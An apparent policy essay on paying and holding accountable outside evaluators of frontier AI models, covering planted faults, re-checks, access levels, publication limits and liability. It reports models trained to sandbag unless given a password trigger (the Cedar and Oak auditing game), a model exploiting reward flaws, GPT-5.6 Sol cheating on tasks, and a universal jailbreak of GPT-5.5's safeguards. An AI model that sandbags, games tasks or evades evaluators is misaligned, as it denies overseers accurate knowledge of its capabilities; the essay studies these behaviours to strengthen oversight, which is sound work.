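The model assumes that companies can see how good their evaluator is, which is plausible for METR but less so for a new IVO. Its more serious weakness is the assumption that the government always learns when an evaluator has missed something. If the government learned of only one miss in ten, an evaluator that did no work would usually keep its fee, and the fee would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1 to make investing worthwhile. Withholding pay therefore works only if the sponsor has some way to find missed faults.

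### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to get strangers' computers to check one another's work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, study a system in which one participant trains an AI model for payment and others repeat a few randomly chosen stages to confirm that the training was genuine. They describe the *verifier's dilemma* as follows:

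1. If the checks work, nobody cheats.
2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best to report success without checking.
3. If every verifier does this, the checks no longer work.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if verifiers report only success or failure, no payment rule based on those reports can produce an equilibrium in which everyone is reliably honest. This is because, when the trainer is honest, a verifier that has done nothing can submit the same report as one that did all the work. The proof covers the vigilant fee, and it also applies to an evaluator that reports only that it found no evidence of danger.

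Verifiers may also do only part of the job. In one of the paper's calculations, a verifier was supposed to check 50 stages, and dishonest trainers faked 10% of theirs. Even when many trainers were dishonest, verifiers could do best by checking only 20 to 30 stages. This makes sense because 20 checks have about an 88% chance of including at least one faked stage and 30 have about a 96% chance, so the last 20 add less than 4 percentage points.

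The paper's remedy is to plant *flags* for verifiers to find. The trainer creates them by running a random 20% of the stages with a different, prescribed sequence of random numbers. Flags don't harm the finished model, but a verifier can only identify one by repeating the stage. They come in two kinds, and the verifier must report which kind it found, so it can't just write "flag" whenever a stage looks odd. The trainer seals a list of the flags beforehand, the verifiers seal their reports, and everyone then opens them together. A correctly identified flag earns a reward, and a wrong report incurs a penalty twice as large.

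The flags add little work. In a test on small image-recognition models, checking 5% of the stages took each verifier 6.1% of the original training time. Because most stages have no flag, the reward per flag is many times the cost of checking one stage. The paper sets it at more than 11 times if 20% of stages have flags, and the same formula gives 41 times if 5% do.

The experiments tested whether the system catches cheating trainers. The evidence that verifiers will do their work is mathematical, and the study includes no observations of how real organisations respond to the payments. The system also requires a repeated stage to produce exactly the same result, which is rarely possible in tests of frontier models.

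### Paying verifiers to agree

A sponsor that can't tell which verifier is right might use *peer prediction*, which pays each verifier according to how its report relates to the others' reports. The simplest version pays for agreement. If the others check carefully and report honestly, a verifier's best chance of agreeing with them is to do the same.

But verifiers can agree without checking anything. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and a careful verifier finds 80% of the faults and raises no false alarms. Two careful verifiers agree on 96.8% of claims. Two verifiers that approve everything agree on all of them and save the cost of checking. If one verifier is careful and the other approves everything, they still agree on 92% of claims. Checking would therefore raise the second verifier's rate of agreement by only 4.8 percentage points, so a $10,000 check is worthwhile only if the payment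 for agreement exceeds about $208,000 per claim.

Some versions of peer prediction deal with blanket approval by deducting the agreement expected by chance. Two verifiers that approve everything then earn nothing, because all their agreement is expected. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows why this isn't enough. In its main example, students who grade one another's essays can agree on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, without reading it. Evaluators could similarly agree by objecting whenever a developer's safety report is short.

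| What both verifiers do | Pay for agreement | Pay after deducting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Check carefully | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Approve everything | 1.00 | 0 |
| Object to the shortest half of the reports | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These are average payments per claim, in units of the full payment for agreement. Under the improved rule, the lazy verifiers in the bottom row earn over four times as much as the careful ones, and they don't need to talk to each other if the superficial feature is obvious enough. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that a payment rule cannot guarantee that honest work pays best if it uses only the verifiers' own reports and works without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. In some of the experiments they cite, people reported honestly, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

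*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which many people and programs judge the individual steps of an AI model's reasoning. The judges seal their votes to prevent copying, much as verifiers can seal their findings (Section 5). But sealing doesn't stop judges from approving everything, which is tempting because 70% to 85% of the steps are typically correct.

The paper's payment example shows how tempting it is to approve every step without checking. A correct vote earns 6 units, and a wrong one costs 8 with a probability of up to 50%. At that probability, an honest human judge who is wrong 30% of the time earns an average of 3 units per step. If 80% of the steps are correct, a judge who approves everything earns an average of 4 units for no work. That judge would also be right more often, so a reputation score would not expose the laziness. Huang and colleagues recognise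 the danger and suggest planting errors to catch such judges.

### Re-checking a sample

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown favour a simpler arrangement. A trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, regrades a random sample of the essays. Students who graded a sampled essay get a reward based on how closely their grades match the assistant's, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. A student's reward no longer depends on the other students, so careful work can be the best choice whatever the others do. An earlier version of this system ran for three years in a large class.

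One could also combine the two methods, using the assistant's grades for the sample and agreement between students for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, for the kinds of peer prediction they examined, this requires more regrading than using the assistant's grades alone, even though it uses more information. The table suggests that this is because paying for agreement can favour superficial judgements, so the re-checks have to cancel that advantage before they do any good.

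However, skipped work is easier to catch by regrading essays than by re-checking safety claims, because an essay can deserve any of several grades. If an evaluator reports only that a claim holds, a re-check exposes a skipped check only when the claim is false. Suppose again that 10% of claims are false, and that an evaluator loses $100,000 when a re-check reveals a fault it missed. If the sponsor re-checked every claim perfectly, an evaluator that did no work would lose an average of $10,000 per claim, while a careful one that misses 20% of the faults would lose $2,000. The $8,000 difference is still less than the $10,000 an evaluator saves by doing no work.

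A sponsor can do much better by comparing details. In Gujarat, the technicians repeated pollution readings, which could expose an invented reading even at a clean plant because the invented number was likely to be wrong. For an AI model, the sponsor could re-run a sample of an evaluator's attacks and compare the model's responses with the evaluator's records. If re-runs always exposed invented results and the penalty were $100,000, re-checking one claim in ten would remove the gain from skipping a $10,000 check. Because AI models often respond differently to the same prompt, the sponsor would need to compare results over many runs and shouldn't punish a single mismatch.

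Re-running tests still can't show what an evaluator failed to try. An evaluator that made ten weak attacks and recorded them accurately would pass the re-check. To find out whether the evaluator searched well enough, the sponsor needs a fault it already knows about.

### How much to pay and how often to plant

Planted faults can restore the effort that verifiers lose by relying on one another. Section 2 derived the effort e that each of n verifiers chooses when all benefit from a discovery. If each also earns a reward for what it finds itself, the condition becomes

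e = k(1 − e)^(n−1) + s.

Here s is the individual reward for finding a planted fault, multiplied by the chance that the claim contains one. Each verifier can earn this reward whether or not the others find the same fault. The equation assumes that a given search is as likely to reveal a planted fault as a real one.

With k = 0.8, a lone verifier chooses an effort of 0.8 without any reward. To keep each of two verifiers at that level, s must be 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.64.

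| Verifiers | s needed to keep effort at 0.8 | Joint detection without s | Joint detection with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 69% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 72% | 99% |
| 5 | almost 0.80 | 76% | over 99.9% |

With five verifiers, the others are so likely to find a fault that the shared benefit gives each one almost no reason to search. Nearly all of the incentive must therefore come from the individual reward. If one claim in ten contained a planted fault, that reward would have to be about 8 units per fault found, compared with 6.4 for two verifiers.

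A sponsor may not want to keep effort at 0.8. For two verifiers, the extra effort costs 0.44 units and raises joint detection by 27 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a discovery is worth at least about 1.6 units to everyone combined, which is roughly its value to the two verifiers alone. If the public would gain much from a discovery, as with a biological weapons claim, 0.8 is a reasonable target. Otherwise, s = 0.31 is enough to bring both verifiers to 0.62, the effort level that is best for them jointly.

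The advantage of planted faults over a bounty for real ones is that s doesn't shrink as models become safer, and should even rise a little. If real faults became half as common, k would fall to 0.4, and two verifiers would need s = 0.72 to stay at 0.8.

A sponsor can also punish verifiers for missing a planted fault. If skipping a check saves $10,000 and a missed planted fault costs the verifier $100,000, then skipping is unprofitable only if

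planting rate × $100,000 ≥ $10,000.

At least one claim in ten must therefore contain a planted fault if the verifier always finds the fault when it looks. If it finds 80% of them, looking saves it an average of $80,000 per planted fault, so the rate must be at least 12.5%.

The calculation compares a full check with none. Suppose instead that the verifier finds 80% of planted faults in the first half of the work and the rest in the second. The second half costs $5,000 and avoids a $100,000 penalty in only 20% of the claims with planted faults, so the verifier will finish the check only if at least 25% of all claims contain one. A sponsor that can't plant that many should make more of them too hard to find with half a check.

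The sponsor should decide at random for each claim whether to plant a fault. If every batch of ten claims contained exactly one, a verifier that found it in the third claim could safely ignore the remaining seven.

### What a sponsor can plant

The sponsor can plant a fault in a copy of the frontier AI system or its records that only evaluators see, so the fault never has to reach the public.

| Where | Example | Main difficulty |
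|---|---|---|
| Test records | A log that shows staff skipped a promised test | It has to fit the surrounding records |
| Transcripts | Conversations in which an AI agent conceals a failed task | Invented text may look unnatural |
| Safeguards | A filter that ignores one narrow category of request | Somebody could release the altered copy by mistake |
| The model | A copy trained to do badly on tests unless it receives a password | Training may change other behaviour too |

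Records are the easiest place to start planting faults. If an evaluator receives 10,000 transcripts, ten of them could be altered. This suits the work of METR and Apollo, which look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's training and internal use. It is harder with METR's team at Anthropic, which has access like an employee's and might hear about the fault from colleagues or notice that a file doesn't match the original.

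Some claims are hard to test with planted faults. To test whether an evaluator can tell that managers ignore test results, a developer would have to ask its managers to lie in interviews. No one should teach a model to help make a biological weapon just to see whether an evaluator notices. A harmless stand-in, such as instructions for an imaginary substance, can test the safeguards instead.

The developer usually has to help plant the faults, since it holds the model, but it shouldn't control the list of them, because it could warn a friendly evaluator or dismiss an embarrassing real fault as a planted one. As in the system that Zhao and colleagues designed, whoever plants the faults should deposit a sealed, dated list in advance, preferably with a regulator, so that any fault not on the list is known to be real.

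### What blind auditing exercises show

Researchers have already planted faults in AI models and asked people to find them. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in how people reward AI systems. The teams did not know what they were looking for, and three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). That paper extends the method to a range of models with different hidden behaviours.

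The UK AI Security Institute and its partners set auditors a harder task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless they received a kind of password, and the other three did not sandbag. Some models also had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so an auditor couldn't identify the sandbagging models just by noticing something odd.

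Both sandbagging models imitated a smaller, weaker one. Cedar did so on most tests, and Oak did so only on hacking tasks. Oak's password was two spaces instead of four at the start of certain lines.

A second team of three or four people then investigated in two rounds.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, examining the models' internal activity | The same, plus training the models |
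| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first round, the auditors suspected all three sound models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second, they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, and its performance rose sharply, which revealed its fault. They also cleared one of the sound models but dropped their correct suspicion of Oak. They ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking task. Later analysis suggests that this training would have exposed its fault.

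The exercise shows that a sponsor can plant subtle faults, hide them from auditors and still know the right answers. It doesn't show how often auditors in general would find such faults, because it involved only one team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) presents it as an evaluation of ten detection methods, which is more accurate than calling it a test of diligence.

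It is also a reason not to punish every miss. These auditors put in 240 person-hours and still judged three models wrongly. A sponsor should first give each planted fault to a team it knows will work hard, and penalise others only for missing faults that this team reliably finds. Harder faults are better suited to rewards. Even then, careful evaluators will miss some planted faults. If they miss 20% of them, one claim in ten contains one, and the penalty for a miss is $100,000, they will lose an average of $2,000 per claim. The fee has to cover this on top of the $10,000 for the work, or good evaluators will refuse the job.

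The sponsor needs to penalize false alarms as well as misses, because auditors punished only for misses are safest objecting to everything. In AISI's exercise, the auditors could win only by catching both sandbagging models without accusing the sound ones, and they had to give understandable evidence for each accusation. A sponsor could set the same conditions.

### Cost and ways to cheat

The final game took the auditors 48 person-hours per model, not counting the time they spent preparing their methods or the other team's work on building the models. An evaluator with four days before a release can hardly spend that long on a decoy. Faults hidden in material that the evaluator has to read anyway take much less of its time, because an altered transcript adds only a few minutes and doesn't require a separate investigation, as a separate model does.

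Altering a model can also have unintended effects on its performance. When AISI's team gave two sound models their harmless quirks, the models' performance on hacking tasks fell by about ten percentage points, and the team had to leave those tasks out. Results from an altered copy may not apply to the real model, so the evaluator has to test both versions without knowing which is which, and the sponsor should use only the real model's results to judge the release.

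Evaluators will also learn to recognise the faults. If a fault is crude, a crude check is enough to earn the reward. Zhao and colleagues decided against inserting completely fake training runs because a verifier could identify one by checking a single stage instead of 50. *AuditBench* similarly argues that models that readily admit to their hidden behaviour when asked are too easy to detect to be a useful test. Huang and colleagues suggest mixing obvious errors, subtle ones and ones that require expert knowledge. A careful judge's approval rate should vary with the difficulty, while the rate of a judge who approves everything will barely change. They haven't reported a trial of this, but it would be easy to run.

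Even realistic planted faults become less useful with reuse, because evaluators work for several developers and remember what they found. Sponsors therefore need a steady supply of new faults. Malenfant's experiment with optimised instructions suggests that the problem is worse if an evaluator tunes its AI agents on past planted faults.

The hardest problem is that evaluators may look only for the kinds of fault the sponsor can plant. Suppose that logs are much easier to alter than safeguards, so 90% of planted faults are in the logs. An evaluator that wants to keep its fee will spend most of its time reading logs, even if a weakness in the safeguards would do far more harm. The sponsor should therefore plant more faults where real ones would do more harm, and pay a fixed fee for work on claims where it can't plant any. It can use re-checks to confirm that the evaluator did that work.

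Planted faults also allow the capture-recapture estimate from Section 5 with only one evaluator. If the evaluator finds eight of ten planted faults and four real ones, about one real fault probably remains. This estimate of remaining faults is too low if the evaluator concentrates on planted faults. When a real fault emerges later, the sponsor should check how many planted faults of the same kind the evaluator found. If it found nearly all of them but missed the real one, the planted faults were probably too easy or too familiar.

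## Access, publication and penalties for missed faults

Planted faults and re-checks help a sponsor judge how well an evaluator searches the material it has. But the evaluator's agreement with the developer determines what material it gets and how much of the results others can read. If the agreement also leaves unclear who had to check a claim, nobody faces a penalty for missing a fault in it.

### How contract terms change the return on effort

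Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a fault and a single evaluator is looking for it. Publishing the finding would earn the evaluator credit worth 0.5 units. Missing the fault would cost it 0.3 units on average, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever notices the miss or traces it to the evaluator. An effort of e again costs e²/2, but e is now the chance of finding the fault if it lies somewhere the evaluator can look. If the evaluator can see a share a of the places where the fault might be, its best effort is

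e = a × (0.5 + 0.3),

and the chance that it finds the fault is a × e.

| Terms | Effort | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, free publication, clear responsibility | 0.80 | 80% |
| Nobody is responsible for a miss | 0.50 | 50% |
| The evaluator can't publish | 0.30 | 30% |
| The evaluator sees half of what it needs | 0.40 | 20% |
| Half the access and no publication | 0.15 | 8% |

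Halving an evaluator's access cuts detection to a quarter of its previous level, because half of the possible faults are out of reach and the evaluator searches half as hard when each hour is less likely to turn anything up. This assumes that the search still takes as many hours. If the evaluator has only half the files to read and needs only half the hours, effort stays at 0.80 and detection falls to 40%. The larger drop fits an evaluator that is allowed to question a model but not look inside it, since it has to do the same search with worse tools.

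### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, which they believe match the three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information | Where it might be enough |
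|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send it requests and read its answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, white-box | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

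The code's own labels can mislead. On this reading, what it calls "best practice" is the lowest level, below "the state of the art".

Higher access levels can help auditors find hidden abilities. In the sandbagging exercise in Section 7, the auditors exposed Cedar's only by training it, which an evaluator at AL1 couldn't do. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on existing practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, so they don't estimate how many more faults each level would reveal. The levels also concern dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator at AL3 might still not know whether staff ran the tests they had promised.

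Too little time can undo the benefit of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations let outsiders design their own tests and repeat doubtful ones, but they occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release.

AISI's access to GPT-5.5 ended too early for it to verify that OpenAI had fixed a flaw AISI found in the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

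The first search was worthwhile because it led to a repair. But AISI's evidence did not cover the claim that mattered to the public, that the released safeguards worked. The gap also blurs responsibility, because if somebody later breaks the launch version, AISI can fairly reply that it never managed to test that version. A right to re-test after every repair would close the gap, and if six hours were enough to break the first version, the re-test need not take long.

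### What evaluators may publish

The four arrangements in the table give evaluators very different freedom to report.

| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Customer data, legally privileged material, some details of model architecture | Whether it thinks each redaction was justified |
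| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Confidential details; unconfirmed statements by staff | How redactions affect its conclusions; when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and what difference that made |
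| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The model through an online interface, and written answers | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had to approve its post |

Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's publications, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. The categories in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. This arrangement is exceptional even at Anthropic. Evaluators at its lowest level, such as SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News.

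Anthropic's exclusions include material covered by legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a serious incident, so METR may never see the most informative account of it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve the participating Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, controls the wording of its report, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

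The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but it will get no public credit for any fault it finds there, however important. Only OpenAI and its board committee will know about the finding, so its value to Transluce depends on what they do with it. An evaluator with six weeks and a reputation to build has good reason to spend most of that time on released models, even though an early warning would help most with unreleased ones.

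Apollo's written terms are somewhat better. Under the conditions thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is sensible in that staff may be wrong in casual conversation, but it also means Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard before it can tell the public. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which makes refusing a little embarrassing for OpenAI.

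OpenAI can also withhold information on the broad grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports. Staff who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

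Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. This right is valuable because it lets readers learn about restrictions that would otherwise be hidden. But readers who learn that a redaction weakened a conclusion still can't judge by how much, because they can't see the missing evidence.

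### The approval of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol took place under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

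The post reports that METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. OpenAI allowed these unfavorable findings to be published, which suggests that it kept to the informal understanding. But this case is weak evidence about approval rights in general, because outsiders never see the reports that a developer blocks or an evaluator softens in advance.

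METR's reassuring conclusions also depended partly on OpenAI's cooperation. METR thought OpenAI would probably detect catastrophic misalignment, partly because OpenAI had already caught lesser misbehaviour and told METR about internal incidents. An evaluator that hopes to be told about such incidents again risks losing that information if it publishes a hostile report, whatever the contract says about approval.

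METR (2025) also needed OpenAI's approval to publish an earlier review of safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b. By contrast, the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it. METR adds that this pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability either, and an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR has not meant to claim that it audited anything. This means that no outside party has accepted responsibility for faults in Sol that testing could have revealed, so the 0.3-unit penalty for a miss in the example above may be close to zero in practice.

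### Why developers set limits

METR itself finds it very reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive technical details. Developers have several reasons for going further.

Security is the reason for limiting access that matters most to the public. An evaluator that can train a model or study its filters learns how to get past them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Access can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal its size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Privacy is a concern because usage records contain customers' conversations. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider may also lose legal privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court.

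Most of these problems have partial solutions that other industries already use. Evaluators can work in an on-site reading room or use temporary accounts, and the developer can log every file they open. Some interfaces let evaluators analyse a model's internals without obtaining a copy of it. Evaluators can also limit access among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which confines information to a closed group within METR. These measures take staff time, so Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a dedicated liaison.

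These reasons justify withholding particular details much better than they justify a veto over conclusions. An outsider can test them, as METR (2026) did when it examined all five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR thought that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It judged that disclosing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. A developer that expects this kind of review has less to gain from calling an embarrassing passage a trade secret.

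### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to the evaluator. In October 2026, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang said publicly that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

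OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not publish details. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

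The former employees dispute this. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next.

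Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information, and the three researchers may not have heard the full case against them. Whoever is right, if staff don't know what their former colleagues did wrong, the safe course is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

Clear written permission can help an employee who wants to assist METR. Anthropic's rule lets staff share everything outside a few listed categories, so they know what is allowed. OpenAI's list of approved people is more restrictive. It may reassure the people on it, but an engineer on another team who notices a problem still has to ask the company before discussing it.

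### Audit cards

Readers can allow for limits on an evaluator only if they know about them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard set of disclosures:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and which changes would make the findings out of date
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
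- how someone chose them and who paid them
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how to report errors

The card should also justify the main choices and state the assumptions and limitations. Stating them would have been especially useful for GPT-5.5. If the card had said that any change to the safeguards made AISI's results out of date, readers would have known at once that those results did not cover the launch version.

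Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, to see how much evaluators already disclosed. Reports scored 2 on a topic for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were selected and paid. Only seven reports gave any information on access. Only three gave any on selection and payment, and none of those three came from METR, Apollo or AISI.

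The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a careful evaluation could score poorly. They also predate the AEF-1 standard, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. Since then, METR has put notes on independence at the top of some reports, which supply some of the missing information.

An audit card makes it harder to pass off a small check as a large one. If two evaluators report no evidence of danger, but one spent 30 specialist hours with AL1 and the other 300 with AL3, readers can give the second report more weight. They still can't tell whether the 300 hours went into difficult attacks or routine ones. An evaluator could also pad its hours to look thorough, so the card is most useful alongside re-checks of the work.

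### What a missed fault can cost an evaluator

Lost reputation is the only penalty that needs no new institution. It works only if somebody discovers the fault and knows who should have found it. When several evaluators have vague assignments, each can say that the fault fell outside its scope. The penalty also requires that the evaluator care more about the public's opinion than about the developer's.

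*Loss of licence* is much harsher, because it ends an evaluator's work for every client. In the example in Section 6, an evaluator lost 4 units when it lost one client, so an evaluator with five such clients would lose 20 units with its licence. But a regulator will hesitate to impose this penalty when only two organisations can test for biological risks and the law requires those tests. Suspending an evaluator from one kind of claim, or requiring a second signature on its reports for a year, would be easier to carry out and so a more believable threat.

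*Inspection by an oversight board* can identify poor auditing before a disaster occurs. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB, which oversees US financial auditors, annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. It reviews selected audits and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. A similar board for AI could penalise an evaluator that skipped half of its planned attacks, even if the model proved sound. This suits frontier AI well because serious faults may be rare and take years to surface.

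An AI board would have fewer standards to inspect against, however, because evaluators of frontier models have agreed on few methods so far. If the board checked only that paperwork was complete, it would reward evaluators for producing paperwork. There is also a trade-off over when to publish criticism. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix them, but in the meantime clients and investors don't know about them.

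*Liability* makes the evaluator pay people harmed by a fault it carelessly missed, so the penalty can reflect the size of the harm, and no official has to decide to act. But a victim has to trace the harm back to the fault and show that a careful evaluator would have found it. That will be hard for biological misuse, and harder still without a record of what the evaluator tried. The federal draft would remove this penalty by protecting independent verification organisations from most lawsuits, leaving only the other three penalties.

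### Shared and separate liability

Suppose that n identical verifiers check the same claim and gain nothing from finding a fault except avoiding a penalty. The penalty for a miss is 0.8 units, already multiplied by the chance that a fault exists. It can fall on them in three ways:

- *Shared*: if all of them miss the fault, they split a single penalty of 0.8, so e = (0.8/n)(1 − e)^(n−1).
- *Full for a joint miss*: if all of them miss the fault, each pays 0.8, so e = 0.8(1 − e)^(n−1).
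- *Separate*: each pays 0.8 whenever it misses the fault itself, even if another verifier finds it, so e = 0.8.

| Verifiers | Joint detection, shared | Joint detection, full for a joint miss | Joint detection, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 49% | 69% | 96% |
| 5 | 42% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 83% | almost 100% |

Under shared liability, each additional verifier makes it more likely that the fault goes undetected, as happens when a sponsor splits a reward (Section 2). Separate liability prevents this because each verifier that misses the fault faces the full penalty, even if another verifier catches it. The figures for large groups are too optimistic if the verifiers make the same mistakes.

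Courts can't easily impose a separate penalty on each verifier that misses a fault. When one verifier finds the fault and the developer repairs it, nobody is harmed, so nobody can sue the verifiers that missed it. Courts also generally compensate victims only for what they lost, so five verifiers can't each be made to pay for the whole loss. Separate penalties therefore have to come from contracts, licences or an oversight board. They don't require planted faults, because any fault that one verifier finds can be used to test the others that examined the same claim, provided they all reported separately before comparing notes.

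The legal rule matters more when one verifier has no money. Suppose one of two verifiers can't pay and so makes no effort. If victims can recover the whole loss from the other, that verifier faces the full 0.8 and joint detection is 80%. If each owes only its own half of the loss, the solvent verifier chooses an effort of 0.4 and joint detection is 40%. Since 1995, US securities law has generally limited a careless auditor's liability to its own share, while an auditor that knowingly broke the law can owe the whole loss. This approach keeps some of the deterrent against dishonesty and makes it less risky for a wealthy firm to work alongside a poor one.

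### When liability is too heavy

Raising the penalty for a missed fault stops increasing an evaluator's effort once the penalty exceeds what the evaluator can pay. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If that were all the money an evaluator had, a judgment of $10 billion would cost it no more than one of $100 million, since either would bankrupt it.

Heavy liability can also drive out careful evaluators, because careless ones with few assets can undercut them. Suppose that 10% of models are faulty and each missed fault leads to a claim of 100 units. A careful evaluator with 100 units of assets misses 20% of faults, so it expects to lose 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 units per job. A careless one misses half of the faults but has only 5 units of assets to lose, so it expects to lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.25 units. The careless evaluator can therefore charge 1.75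 units less, even before counting what it saves by doing less work. Requiring every evaluator to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital would narrow this difference, but it would also keep out small nonprofits, which have much of the expertise.

Evaluators that stay may object too often. In the same example, if the careful evaluator searches and finds nothing, the model still has a 0.02/0.92 = 2.2% chance of being faulty, assuming the evaluator never raises a false alarm. Approving the model is worthwhile only if the liability for a miss is less than 45 times the evaluator's loss from a mistaken objection. If the liability is higher, the evaluator does best to object to every model, so it has no reason to search. A less obvious response is to approve the model in a report with so many caveats that nobody could hold the evaluator to it.

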